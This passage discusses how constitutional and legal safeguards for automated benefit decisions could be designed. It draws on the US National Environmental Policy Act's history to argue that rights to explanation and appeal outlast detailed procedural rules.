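A detailed rule can become wrong quickly. If a constitution required officials to spend 20 minutes on every benefit claim, better software could make the requirement pointless within a few years. A right to get an explanation, see the evidence and appeal to someone outside the agency would probably stay useful longer. It would also let later legislators decide whether people or software should handle the first application.

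Procedures can last a long time without producing the results their supporters wanted. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law only forbids uninformed decisions, so an agency that has done the study may still choose the more damaging option. The studies also became slow. The White House's environmental council found that full impact statements took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Opponents of a wind farm or a railway could use the procedure to delay it, even if the project would benefit the environment. Congress added deadlines and page limits in 2023.

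A duty to study every automated system before using it could suffer from both problems. An agency might publish a long assessment and change nothing, while a supplier of older software might sue to delay a better replacement. An appeal is harder to turn into a formality if the person hearing it can reverse the decision and the claimant keeps receiving money until the ruling. A hostile government could still leave the appeals body short of staff. The law could discourage this by letting the claimant win automatically if nobody hears her case within, say, 90 days, so that underfunding the body would cost the government more than funding it.
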